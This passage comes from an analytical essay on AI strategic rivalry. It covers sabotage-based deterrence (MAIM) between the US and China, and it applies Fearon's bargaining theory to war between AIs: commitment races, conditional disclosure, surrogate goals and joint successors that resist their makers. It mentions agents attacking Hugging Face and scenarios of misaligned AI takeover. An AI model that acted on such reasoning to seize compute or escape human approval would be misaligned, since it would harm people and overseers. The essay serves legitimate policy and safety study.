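- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the standoff slows AI development by at least six months. But his second step already includes the six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the other 17%, China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, so it either keeps building under attack or goes to war.

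A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), supports the forecast with game theory. It starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Root chose the payoffs himself, so the model doesn't show how real governments value these outcomes.

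War games also give some support, though players don't have to live with the consequences of a war. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes an exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies. In the exercise, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

So far, governments' behaviour counts against the forecast. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

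Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that ideas about acceptable behaviour can change. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points are a good reason to expect governments to have plans for sabotage, but a much weaker reason to expect a president to order a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

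### Could a rival see the threshold in time?

The recommendation works only if the threat changes what the other side does. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The target must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and the rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the target's expected gain, and the target's leaders must respond to such harms and gains. A further condition, not on his list, is that these leaders must believe their country will be safe if they hold back, since otherwise they have no reason to do so.

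Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at a huge fleet of AIs that design the next generation of AIs without human help. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. He expects companies to automate their research gradually, so no single step would look like crossing a line. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can gain abilities through further training or better software around it. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all of this from outside the company.

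AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw similar problems and were divided over red lines for autonomous research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk people are worried about. Another, from a leading AI company, thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A government that needs three months to notice and one month to decide could interrupt a recursion that takes a year, but it would be too late to stop one that takes six weeks.

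They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out exactly where the limit lies. One weakness of the comparison is that a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, but a government might not notice when AI research in another country starts to speed up.

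Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state would be using the threat to get inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but other states have good reason to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with their own spies and move gradually to agreed checks, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. This makes sense if the spies are good enough to keep both sides calm in the meantime.

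In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but say that the danger comes from any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine. But a government that adopts one will also prepare the attacks and tell its rival about them, and the rival may then be more likely to treat an accident as sabotage.

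### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay a rival's AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners and hardware, and operators could turn off the power before an attack reached most of the chips. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis observed, players sabotaged each other's AI projects, but nothing they tried, including physical strikes, halted development.

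Mazarr is blunter about physical attacks, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure that an attacker would need to hit them all. Chips are still very concentrated. China might also plant hidden code in an American model, or just claim that it had, and the American armed forces might then be afraid to use their own AI.

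Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a superintelligence. A state that expects attacks has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If it protects its project and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other countries learn that it is trying to dominate them and can consider "sober next steps". These steps presumably include the more violent attacks that the escalation ladder was supposed to make unnecessary.

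A threat of sabotage may not deter a state if the sabotage sometimes fails. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 1, and sabotage works 90% of the time. Racing then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, while holding back is worth 0, so the state races. To stop it, the rival would have to succeed more than 99% of the time, or add a punishment that did more than 10 in damage whenever it succeeded. Abecassis worries about this shift from blocking the project to punishing the country, because attacks on other targets are much more likely to start a wider war.

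The result changes if the leaders think they might lose control of their own AI. Say they put the chance of that at 45% and count losing control as a loss of 100. A completed project is then worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 on average, and sabotage that works 90% of the time is just enough to bring the average value of racing down to zero. The threat of sabotage may therefore work best on governments that already fear what they are building, and worst on those that are sure their AI will obey.

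The threat must also be believable. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, as Delaney notes, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear American retaliation. Gradual escalation could show that they were serious. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their approach with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

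### Would holding back be safe?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or a rival destroys it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so that a state could avoid attack by choosing safer ones. A country would give up less by holding back, since it could keep most of its AI industry. This only works if the rival can tell safe research from dangerous research, so the problem of detecting the threshold remains.

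The state also has to trust that its rival will hold back. In the calculation above, holding back was worth 0 because nobody else won. If China raced ahead after the United States stopped, holding back might be worth -100 to the United States. Delaney expects China would provoke an escalation if it attacked American projects while speeding up its own. But he thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

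Checks on both countries' data centres would be far more convincing than public assurances.

### Punishing an attack and preventing an advance

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. If one country attacks, the other still has enough weapons left to destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has attacked anyone, because the rival is about to become too powerful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference into a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of launching the strike. Striking first breaks even when the prize is worth

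*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 102. With a 10% chance, it would have to be worth 910. Rivals can therefore safely leave a country alone if its weapons can survive a first strike, and that country can safely wait too.

Waiting offers no such protection in the paper's version of an AI race. If the leader's AI is aligned with the leader, the follower loses everything, and if it isn't, both countries face ruin. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same dilemma. It depends on the follower being unable to retaliate against a country with superintelligence, so the argument is much weaker if nuclear submarines and mobile missiles would still work.

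Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts" the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten one. He adds that a state could prevent a strike by reaching superintelligence before its rival acts, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structure is different but think critics are applying the wrong test. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that retaliation would be unreliable and attacks hard to attribute. Neither matters for prevention, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows who did it. That is a fair point about stopping the project, but the victim will still want someone to blame and may choose wrongly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without a government behind them,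 and a similar attack across the Pacific could easily look like a state's first step in an escalation.

### Protection as an alternative

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI. He would back up the promises with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a large effort to make data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race.

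Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and strengthen AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike it, while Hendrycks and Khoja want it to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's approach suits the world he expects, in which superintelligence arrives unevenly over many years and no single advance gives one country control. If progress is sudden, the same protection would shield a reckless project from the only people able to stop it. It would also shield a misaligned AI that had taken over the data centres.

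*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, describes the United States' lack of a clear strategy to deter theft and sabotage as a significant gap. It recommends that the country commit to responses such as sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Such a policy would discourage the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### What a standoff could do to a transition

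Sabotage could hold off a transition for as long as each side could see and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to rely on it for only some years, until they can move to something easier to verify. It might stop working sooner if companies learned to train powerful AIs in hardened underground sites or across many small ones. Until then, it would block both good and bad transitions, because a rival has reason to fear either.

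The standoff could also buy time for a treaty. MIRI's researchers criticize MAIM but don't reject force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, and that states could make it more stable by improving their ability to watch and sabotage each other. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, because these are easier to monitor than automated research. An earlier red line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

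A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets rules for using military force as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Its drafters say that any attack should stop once the threat is gone. They want to keep this option because some governments may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. They say a treaty could leave the threat of force implicit, but they spell it out because they expect clear incentives to make the agreement more effective. States would have to agree on the rules first, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

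War is the third possibility, and it could begin outside the AI industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island had begun. A country with a weak AI industry might also have less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it could not disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models.

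Delaney compares a successful standoff with an unopposed American race on how likely each is to produce an aligned AI and how good the resulting future would be. Suppose a future shared with China is as good as one led by the United States, and a nuclear war is as bad as a misaligned superintelligence. If a slowdown raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 80%, the standoff would be worth up to a 37.5% risk of war. If it raised the chance only to 55%, the acceptable risk would fall to about 9%. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether researchers would use the extra time well.

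## Why two AIs might fight when a deal would suit both

Two AI powers that went to war would both lose data centres and factories, and both would know this beforehand. They could avoid these losses by agreeing in advance to roughly the division that the war would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from the puzzle of why states fight anyway. Fearon argued that an explanation has to show why the two sides couldn't find a bargain they both preferred, not just that a state might gain from war. He was writing about states, but the argument works for any two parties that weigh losses against gains, and researchers have since applied it to AIs.

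### The range of possible deals

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 100, such as control of the world's compute. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A should therefore accept any share of at least 45, and B any share of at least 25, which leaves up to 75 for A. So any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is at least as good for both as a war.

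If *p* is A's chance of winning, expressed as a share of the prize, and *c*A and *c*B are the costs of war to each side, A's share can lie anywhere from

*p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B.

The range of deals that suit both sides is as wide as what each would lose by fighting, added together, which here is 30. The range exists even if one side is much stronger, because the deals in it then give that side a larger share.

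Fearon's result assumes that both sides accept there is one true chance of winning, even if they don't know what it is. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely enough to reach a deal both prefer to fighting.

The formula also includes only the costs that the two sides care about. Fearon deliberately left out wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens suffer, though he thought such wars were very important in practice. An AI indifferent to people is in the same position as those leaders. If a war killed a billion people but cost each AI only 1, the range would run from 59 to 61, and a small misjudgement would be enough to miss it.

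### Hidden strength

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. There is a 70% chance that A is the AI described above and a 30% chance that it has a secret weapon that would let it win 90% of the time. With the weapon, A wouldn't accept less than 75. Asking A wouldn't help, because A would claim to have the weapon even if it didn't, to get 75 instead of 45.

B therefore has to guess whether A has the weapon. If B offers 75, A accepts in either case and B keeps 25. If B offers 45, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 55, but an A with the weapon goes to war, which is worth 10 − 15 = −5 to B. The low offer is worth 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × (−5) = 37 to B on average, which is more than 25, so B makes the low offer. There is then a 30% chance of war, although neither side has made a mistake.

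Fearon proves something similar for a model in which one side's cost of fighting is secret. Letting that side talk first changes neither the demand it faces nor the risk of war, because it would make the same claim whatever its true cost.

His historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

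In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures to be especially common between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. Nobody can translate an AI's benchmark score into its chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this sort to learn from. People also can't read an AI's plans from its weights, and many may assume an AI could never be a serious opponent.

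Two AIs would share some of these problems, since they would have no record of past wars either. But they would be unlikely to underestimate each other just because they are AIs. If their developers trained them in similar ways, they might also analyse evidence in the same way, whereas Goldstein worries that people and AIs would draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

### A rival that is getting stronger

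A deal can also fail when both sides know everything. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% this year but will be 90% next year. By then a war would be worth −5 to B, so B would give up the whole prize without a fight. A would be willing to promise B a permanent share of 35 now, because this would leave A with 65, more than the 45 it can expect from a war this year. But next year A would have no reason to keep the promise. B therefore fights now, because it expects 25 from a war this year and nothing from waiting.

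B would wait if A could give it enough before the balance of power shifted. Suppose the prize produces benefits every year, and 10 of the 100 come in the first year. Even if A gave B all of the first year's benefits, B would get only 10 and would still prefer to fight. If 30 came in the first year, A could give B enough to keep it from attacking. In Fearon's model, B attacks only if its coming loss of power is too large, relative to the losses it would suffer by fighting, for A's concessions now to make up for it.

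An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case, because the shift would be huge and A would have little time to make concessions. Goldstein, drawing on later work by Fearon, similarly argues that two sides may be able to keep adjusting a deal if power shifts gradually, but not if it jumps suddenly. He expects AIs to make such jumps, either because new abilities appear unexpectedly during training or because AIs improve themselves.

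Neither side in this example needs bad intentions. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it is sure that A would never start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 did fear Russia's growing strength, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War. He thinks it made Germany more willing to take risks that other problems had created.

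A stronger side can sometimes save the deal by giving up part of its new strength. A could hand B enough chips to keep A's chance of winning at 60%, or accept a limit on training. But the thing they are dividing may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Compute has the same problem, because an AI that gets 60% of the world's chips this year can use them to become stronger and demand 80% next year.

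Goldstein sees a difficulty in any bargain over an AI's right to improve itself or over an off switch, because even a partial concession changes who would win the next dispute.

Surprise attacks cause a related problem. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if it struck first, but only 40% of the time if B did. A can now expect 80 − 15 = 65 from attacking first, so it won't accept a share below 65. B can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from attacking first, so it won't let A have more than 55. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attacked at the same time.

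Fearon thinks the advantage of attacking first is rarely large enough between states to rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Such an advantage probably narrows the range of deals both sides would accept more often than it eliminates it. An AI with copies of its weights in many places would be hard to destroy in one attack, which should reduce the benefit of attacking first, but an attack that seized most of its chips could still be decisive.

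### Stakes that can't be shared

Some prizes are hard to divide. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over that throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Two AIs might similarly disagree about which of them will write the goals of the only superintelligence.

Fearon considers an indivisible prize a weak explanation for war, because the side that gives it up can usually get something else in return, or the two sides can take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 45 and 25 from a war. But an indivisible prize then becomes another commitment problem, because the loser of the draw has no reason to accept the result unless something forces it to.

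An AI's attitude to risk could cause the same difficulty. Suppose both AIs care much more about having everything than about having half, so a share of *x* is worth *x*²/100 to them. The chance of total victory still makes a war worth 45 to A and 25 to B. But A now needs 67% of the prize to be as well off as in a war, and B needs 50%. These add up to 117%, so no ordinary split would work, though a lottery that both had to honour still would. Fearon thought few human leaders had been this fond of gambling, with Hitler as a possible exception. Nobody knows how common such preferences would be among AIs.

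### The race to commit

Even if two AIs could make any promise they liked, they might make the wrong ones. The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) looks at conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with broadly human abilities or better. In one of its essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's two main causes, since both sides could be trying to reach a deal and still choose incompatible demands. Fearon had mentioned coordination failures but thought a few states could solve them by talking.

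In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) gives a reason why talking may come too late. In the original example, A and B avoid war if A gets between 45 and 75 out of 100, so A wants 75 and B wants A to get 45. If A first makes itself unable to accept less than 75, and B finds out, B's best choice is to take the remaining 25. But B can prevent this by committing to a share of 55 before A acts. Each side therefore wants to commit first.

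Kokotajlo compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out the window, but if both do this at once, they crash. The table shows the same game with the numbers from the example, assuming the AIs settle on a 60–40 split if neither commits.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to a share of 55 |
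|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 45, B gets 55 |
| A commits to a share of 75 | A gets 75, B gets 25 | War, worth 45 to A and 25 to B |

A can't lose by committing, because it gets 75 instead of 60 if B stays flexible and 45 either way if B has committed. B is in the same position, so both commit and they fight. If B had asked for only 50, A could have lost by committing, because giving in would have been worth 50 and fighting only 45. Slightly smaller demands can therefore give the other side a reason to wait.

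In Kokotajlo's account, the race to commit depends on what each AI has learned, not on who acts first by the clock. An AI is vulnerable to a rival's commitment once it learns about that commitment, so it has a reason to make its own before it has studied the rival, or the theory of bargaining, very carefully. He gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

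One standard formula for a fair division, Nash's, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Another, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two formulas often agree, but suppose both AIs get nothing without a deal, A values every unit of the prize equally, and B needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. A then gets about 67% of the prize under Nash's formula and about 62% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If A insisted on Nash's formula and B on the other, they could go to war over about 5% of the prize.

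Kokotajlo argues that even an AI that later becomes very intelligent could fail to avoid this, because it would face pressure to commit early, before it was wise enough to resist. People rarely destroy each other over threats, but he answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. He said he held his original claims weakly and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, although by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

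*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. The author still hoped the method could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster, though this is a weaker claim than the title's.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a case in which two AIs can each build a successor that must demand 60% of a resource. If it takes time for each AI to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. An AI could promise to back down if the demands conflicted, but it may prefer to make no exceptions because its rival might respond to the promise by demanding more.

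### What superintelligence would change

Fearon suspected that when states disagree about who would win a war, the difficulty of predicting the outcome may explain more of the disagreement than secret information does. He knew of no clear case in which a leader took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign of greater military strength. Superintelligent AIs should make fewer mistakes in predicting wars, so two of them should have fewer honest disagreements, though each could still have secrets.

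Clifton also sees some reason for optimism about secrets and broken promises. An AI can copy itself and let a rival examine the copy, which no president can do. It might also be able to prove that it will keep a promise. If A could show B that it was permanently unable to take more than 65, next year's shift in power would no longer matter, and B would have no reason to attack.

But AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or understand each other's inner workings. Even an AI that could make itself more transparent might not have the time, because a rival would get ahead while it did so.

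A partial improvement could also do harm. Clifton points out that more credible commitments may encourage AIs to make more threats, and so lead to more damaging conflicts overall. Better commitments do nothing to stop two AIs from binding themselves to incompatible demands, and they give each AI a more effective way to do it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of commitment. Some of its proposed remedies would make AIs better at cooperating, for example by letting them simulate one another. Others would keep people involved in an AI's decisions or limit its power to commit itself. These approaches can conflict, because an AI that must ask a person before acting may be unable to give its rival a firm promise.

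Training could make AIs more willing to fight. Clifton warns that if developers select the AI that scores highest relative to its opponents, they may reward one that hurts opponents even when that leaves it worse off. Suppose B comes to value each unit A loses as much as gaining half a unit itself. The largest share B will let A have then falls from 75 to 65. If B cared only about hurting A, the limit would fall to 45, which is exactly what A can get by fighting, so no deal would be better for both than war.

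Once a war had started, the two sides would also need some way to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have relied on shared boundaries, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons, to make this guess easier. Goldstein fears that people and AIs would lack such boundaries. Two AIs trained on the same human writing might both recognise these boundaries, but they would have less reason than human armies to spare cities if neither lived in one.

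### Proving strength without giving away secrets

If an AI could prove its strength without risk, its rival might learn its secrets without any special agreement. In the earlier example, if A had the secret weapon, it would show it to get 75. If A showed nothing, B could conclude that A had no weapon and safely offer it 45. Economists call this unraveling, because each disclosure makes it easier to infer what those who stay silent are hiding.

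An AI can't usefully prove its strength by revealing a weapon if revealing it destroys the weapon's value. Suppose A would win a war 90% of the time because it has found a hole in B's defences. If A reveals the hole, B will close it, so A says nothing. B, unaware of its weakness, makes a low offer, and the two go to war.

Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this. In Clifton's account, A reveals its secret only if B commits to a particular agreement, including a promise not to use the secret against A. In the example, it could work as follows:

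1. Both AIs commit to a settlement based on A's true chance of winning, whatever that turns out to be.
2. Each makes a copy of itself, and the copies examine one another and the evidence about the hole.
3. The copies report only that A would win 90% of the time, and say nothing about how.
4. The AIs divide the prize 90–10, or hold a lottery with those odds.

With a deal, A gets 90 instead of the 75 it could expect from a war, and B gets 10 instead of −5. Clifton reports a result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that AIs able to make such disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, though they might not choose it. An efficient equilibrium is a stable outcome with no alternative that would be better for everyone.

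The copies would also have to be impossible to bribe, steal or secretly replace. If B's copy could leak a description of the hole, A would be foolish to take part.

### Making failed bargaining less destructive

Conditional disclosure is meant to prevent bargaining from failing. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea the Center on Long-Term Risk credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer, instead makes failure less harmful while leaving each side's demands unchanged. It changes how the parties bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they started with. This is attractive if disagreements about fairness start the war, because the parties don't need to agree on what is fair.

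A surrogate goal is one example. Suppose B threatens to destroy hospitals that A protects unless A gives up some compute. Before anyone makes such a threat, A's developers could train A to respond in exactly the same way to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds (Clifton's example). B could then threaten to run a cloud simulation instead, and A would be just as likely to give in. If A refused and B carried out its threat, B would waste some computer time and nobody would die.

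B has a reason to switch threats if simulating clouds costs it less than attacking hospitals. It gets the same concessions from A, and spends less if A refuses and B carries out the threat. A is no easier to exploit, provided the new goal doesn't make it more willing to give in. People could benefit most, since the threats powerful AIs carry out against each other might cause enormous suffering.

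The other main example is a renegotiation program. Each AI keeps its original demand but adds an instruction for what to do if the demands conflict and the other AI has a similar instruction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's illustration, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second will set off a doomsday device if they can't agree. With renegotiation programs, they still fail to agree, but both try to take over without using the device.

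That would be better for both AIs, but people would still live through two attempted takeovers. A later version by DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantees, under certain assumptions, that neither AI does worse than if it had accepted the other's demand. In the illustration, this would leave the first AI with at least 20% and the second with at least 50%.

AIs may still have reasons not to take part. If failure does less harm, an AI may make larger demands at the start, much as a person with insurance may take more risks. A rival that expects this will join only if the arrangement doesn't encourage larger demands, and researchers haven't settled what would be enough to reassure it. Arguably, surrogate goals also work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments.

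Developers could also accidentally rule out this remedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could allow an exception for that one case. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't certain enough to dismiss the risk that they won't. Its researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements.

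### Building one successor together

The most ambitious remedy is for the two AIs to replace themselves with a single AI that serves both. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". The AIs agree on a treaty, build a successor whose goal is to carry it out, and give the successor enough of their power that neither can break the treaty later. In the scenario *AI 2027*, two rival AIs build such a successor, called Consensus-1.

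A joint successor would deal with the shift in power. If A and B both gave up their chips and weapons, it would no longer matter that A had been about to become stronger. They could also give the successor a goal that combined what each wanted, so they wouldn't have to divide the world into territories.

The simplest way to combine two sets of goals is to give each a fixed weight. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights can be wasteful if the two parties have different beliefs. Their result applies to any agent that acts for several parties, such as a company or a robot. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no change would benefit one party without making another worse off.

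In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a value of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy before they see the cake, although one of them will get nothing.

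In effect, the robot is settling a bet between Alice and Bob. Suppose it starts by giving them equal weight, then multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot sees. If it sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it equally scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so the robot gives her all of it. Over time, a Pareto-optimal agent keeps shifting priority towards the party whose beliefs better predict its observations.

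The policy may be unfair, because many policies can be Pareto-optimal, including one that gives Alice everything from the start. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. Two very good forecasters with the same evidence might agree on so much that they have little left to bet on.

Sharing a successor with an AI could turn out badly for the people who agreed to it. If the AI predicted events better than they did, the successor would gradually give more weight to the AI's goals, even though both sides had willingly agreed to the policy. Each time one side's predictions proved worse, that side would lose influence and have a new reason to regret the deal. The successor would therefore have to be strong enough to resist both of its makers.

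### How much the AIs would have to verify

Almost all of these remedies require the AIs to read or verify each other. B must see that A has a surrogate goal, or B will go on threatening the hospitals. If they built a joint successor, both AIs would have to check its weights for hidden instructions and make sure that neither had kept a secret copy of itself. A rival can examine one copy thoroughly without learning what another copy is doing in a data centre the rival has never found.

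Clifton warns that complex AIs may never be able to disclose everything that matters. The only way to learn how willing an AI is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it in many situations, and even then its rival may not know whether the information disclosed is real. The stronger AI might also be able to understand the weaker one while the weaker one can't understand it, so the weaker AI, which has more to fear, would be less able to check its rival's disclosures.

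The checks don't have to be perfect if a war would be destructive enough. Suppose a joint successor would give A 60 and B 40 if neither has cheated, but an AI gets nothing if its rival has cheated by hiding a way to take over. If A would get 45 from a war, it prefers the successor as long as it thinks the chance that B has cheated is below 25%. B would get only 25 from a war, so it can accept up to a 37.5% chance that A has cheated.

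If each AI would lose only 1 from a war, those limits fall to about 1.7% for A and 2.5% for B. So if people would suffer most of the damage, the AIs would need far better verification before they preferred peace.

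## AI 2027: rival AIs that settle with each other

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which two superhuman AIs, one American and one Chinese, could go to war but make a deal instead. They reach an agreement in both of the scenario's endings. When the American AI is misaligned, the agreement leads to the death of nearly everyone. When it is aligned, people survive and become much richer, though the Chinese government falls.

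### A forecast with two endings

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote the essay on commitment races and used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the group's material into a story. The group meant it as a prediction, with enough detail for readers to check later whether it was right. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the whole draft many times. *AI 2027* also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

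The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through and stay in control from the same starting point. They call its assumptions about alignment optimistic, so the two endings shouldn't be read as equally likely. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't endorse much of what people do in either ending.

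In November 2025 the group explained that the year in the title had been its single most likely date for AI with broadly human abilities, but that it had thought a later date more likely than not. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the scenario's writers found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything slipped in proportion, the deal the AIs make in July 2028 in the slowdown ending would come in about April 2030. This conversion is crude because most of the scenario's later speed comes from AIs doing AI research, which had little effect in 2025.

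### How the rivalry begins

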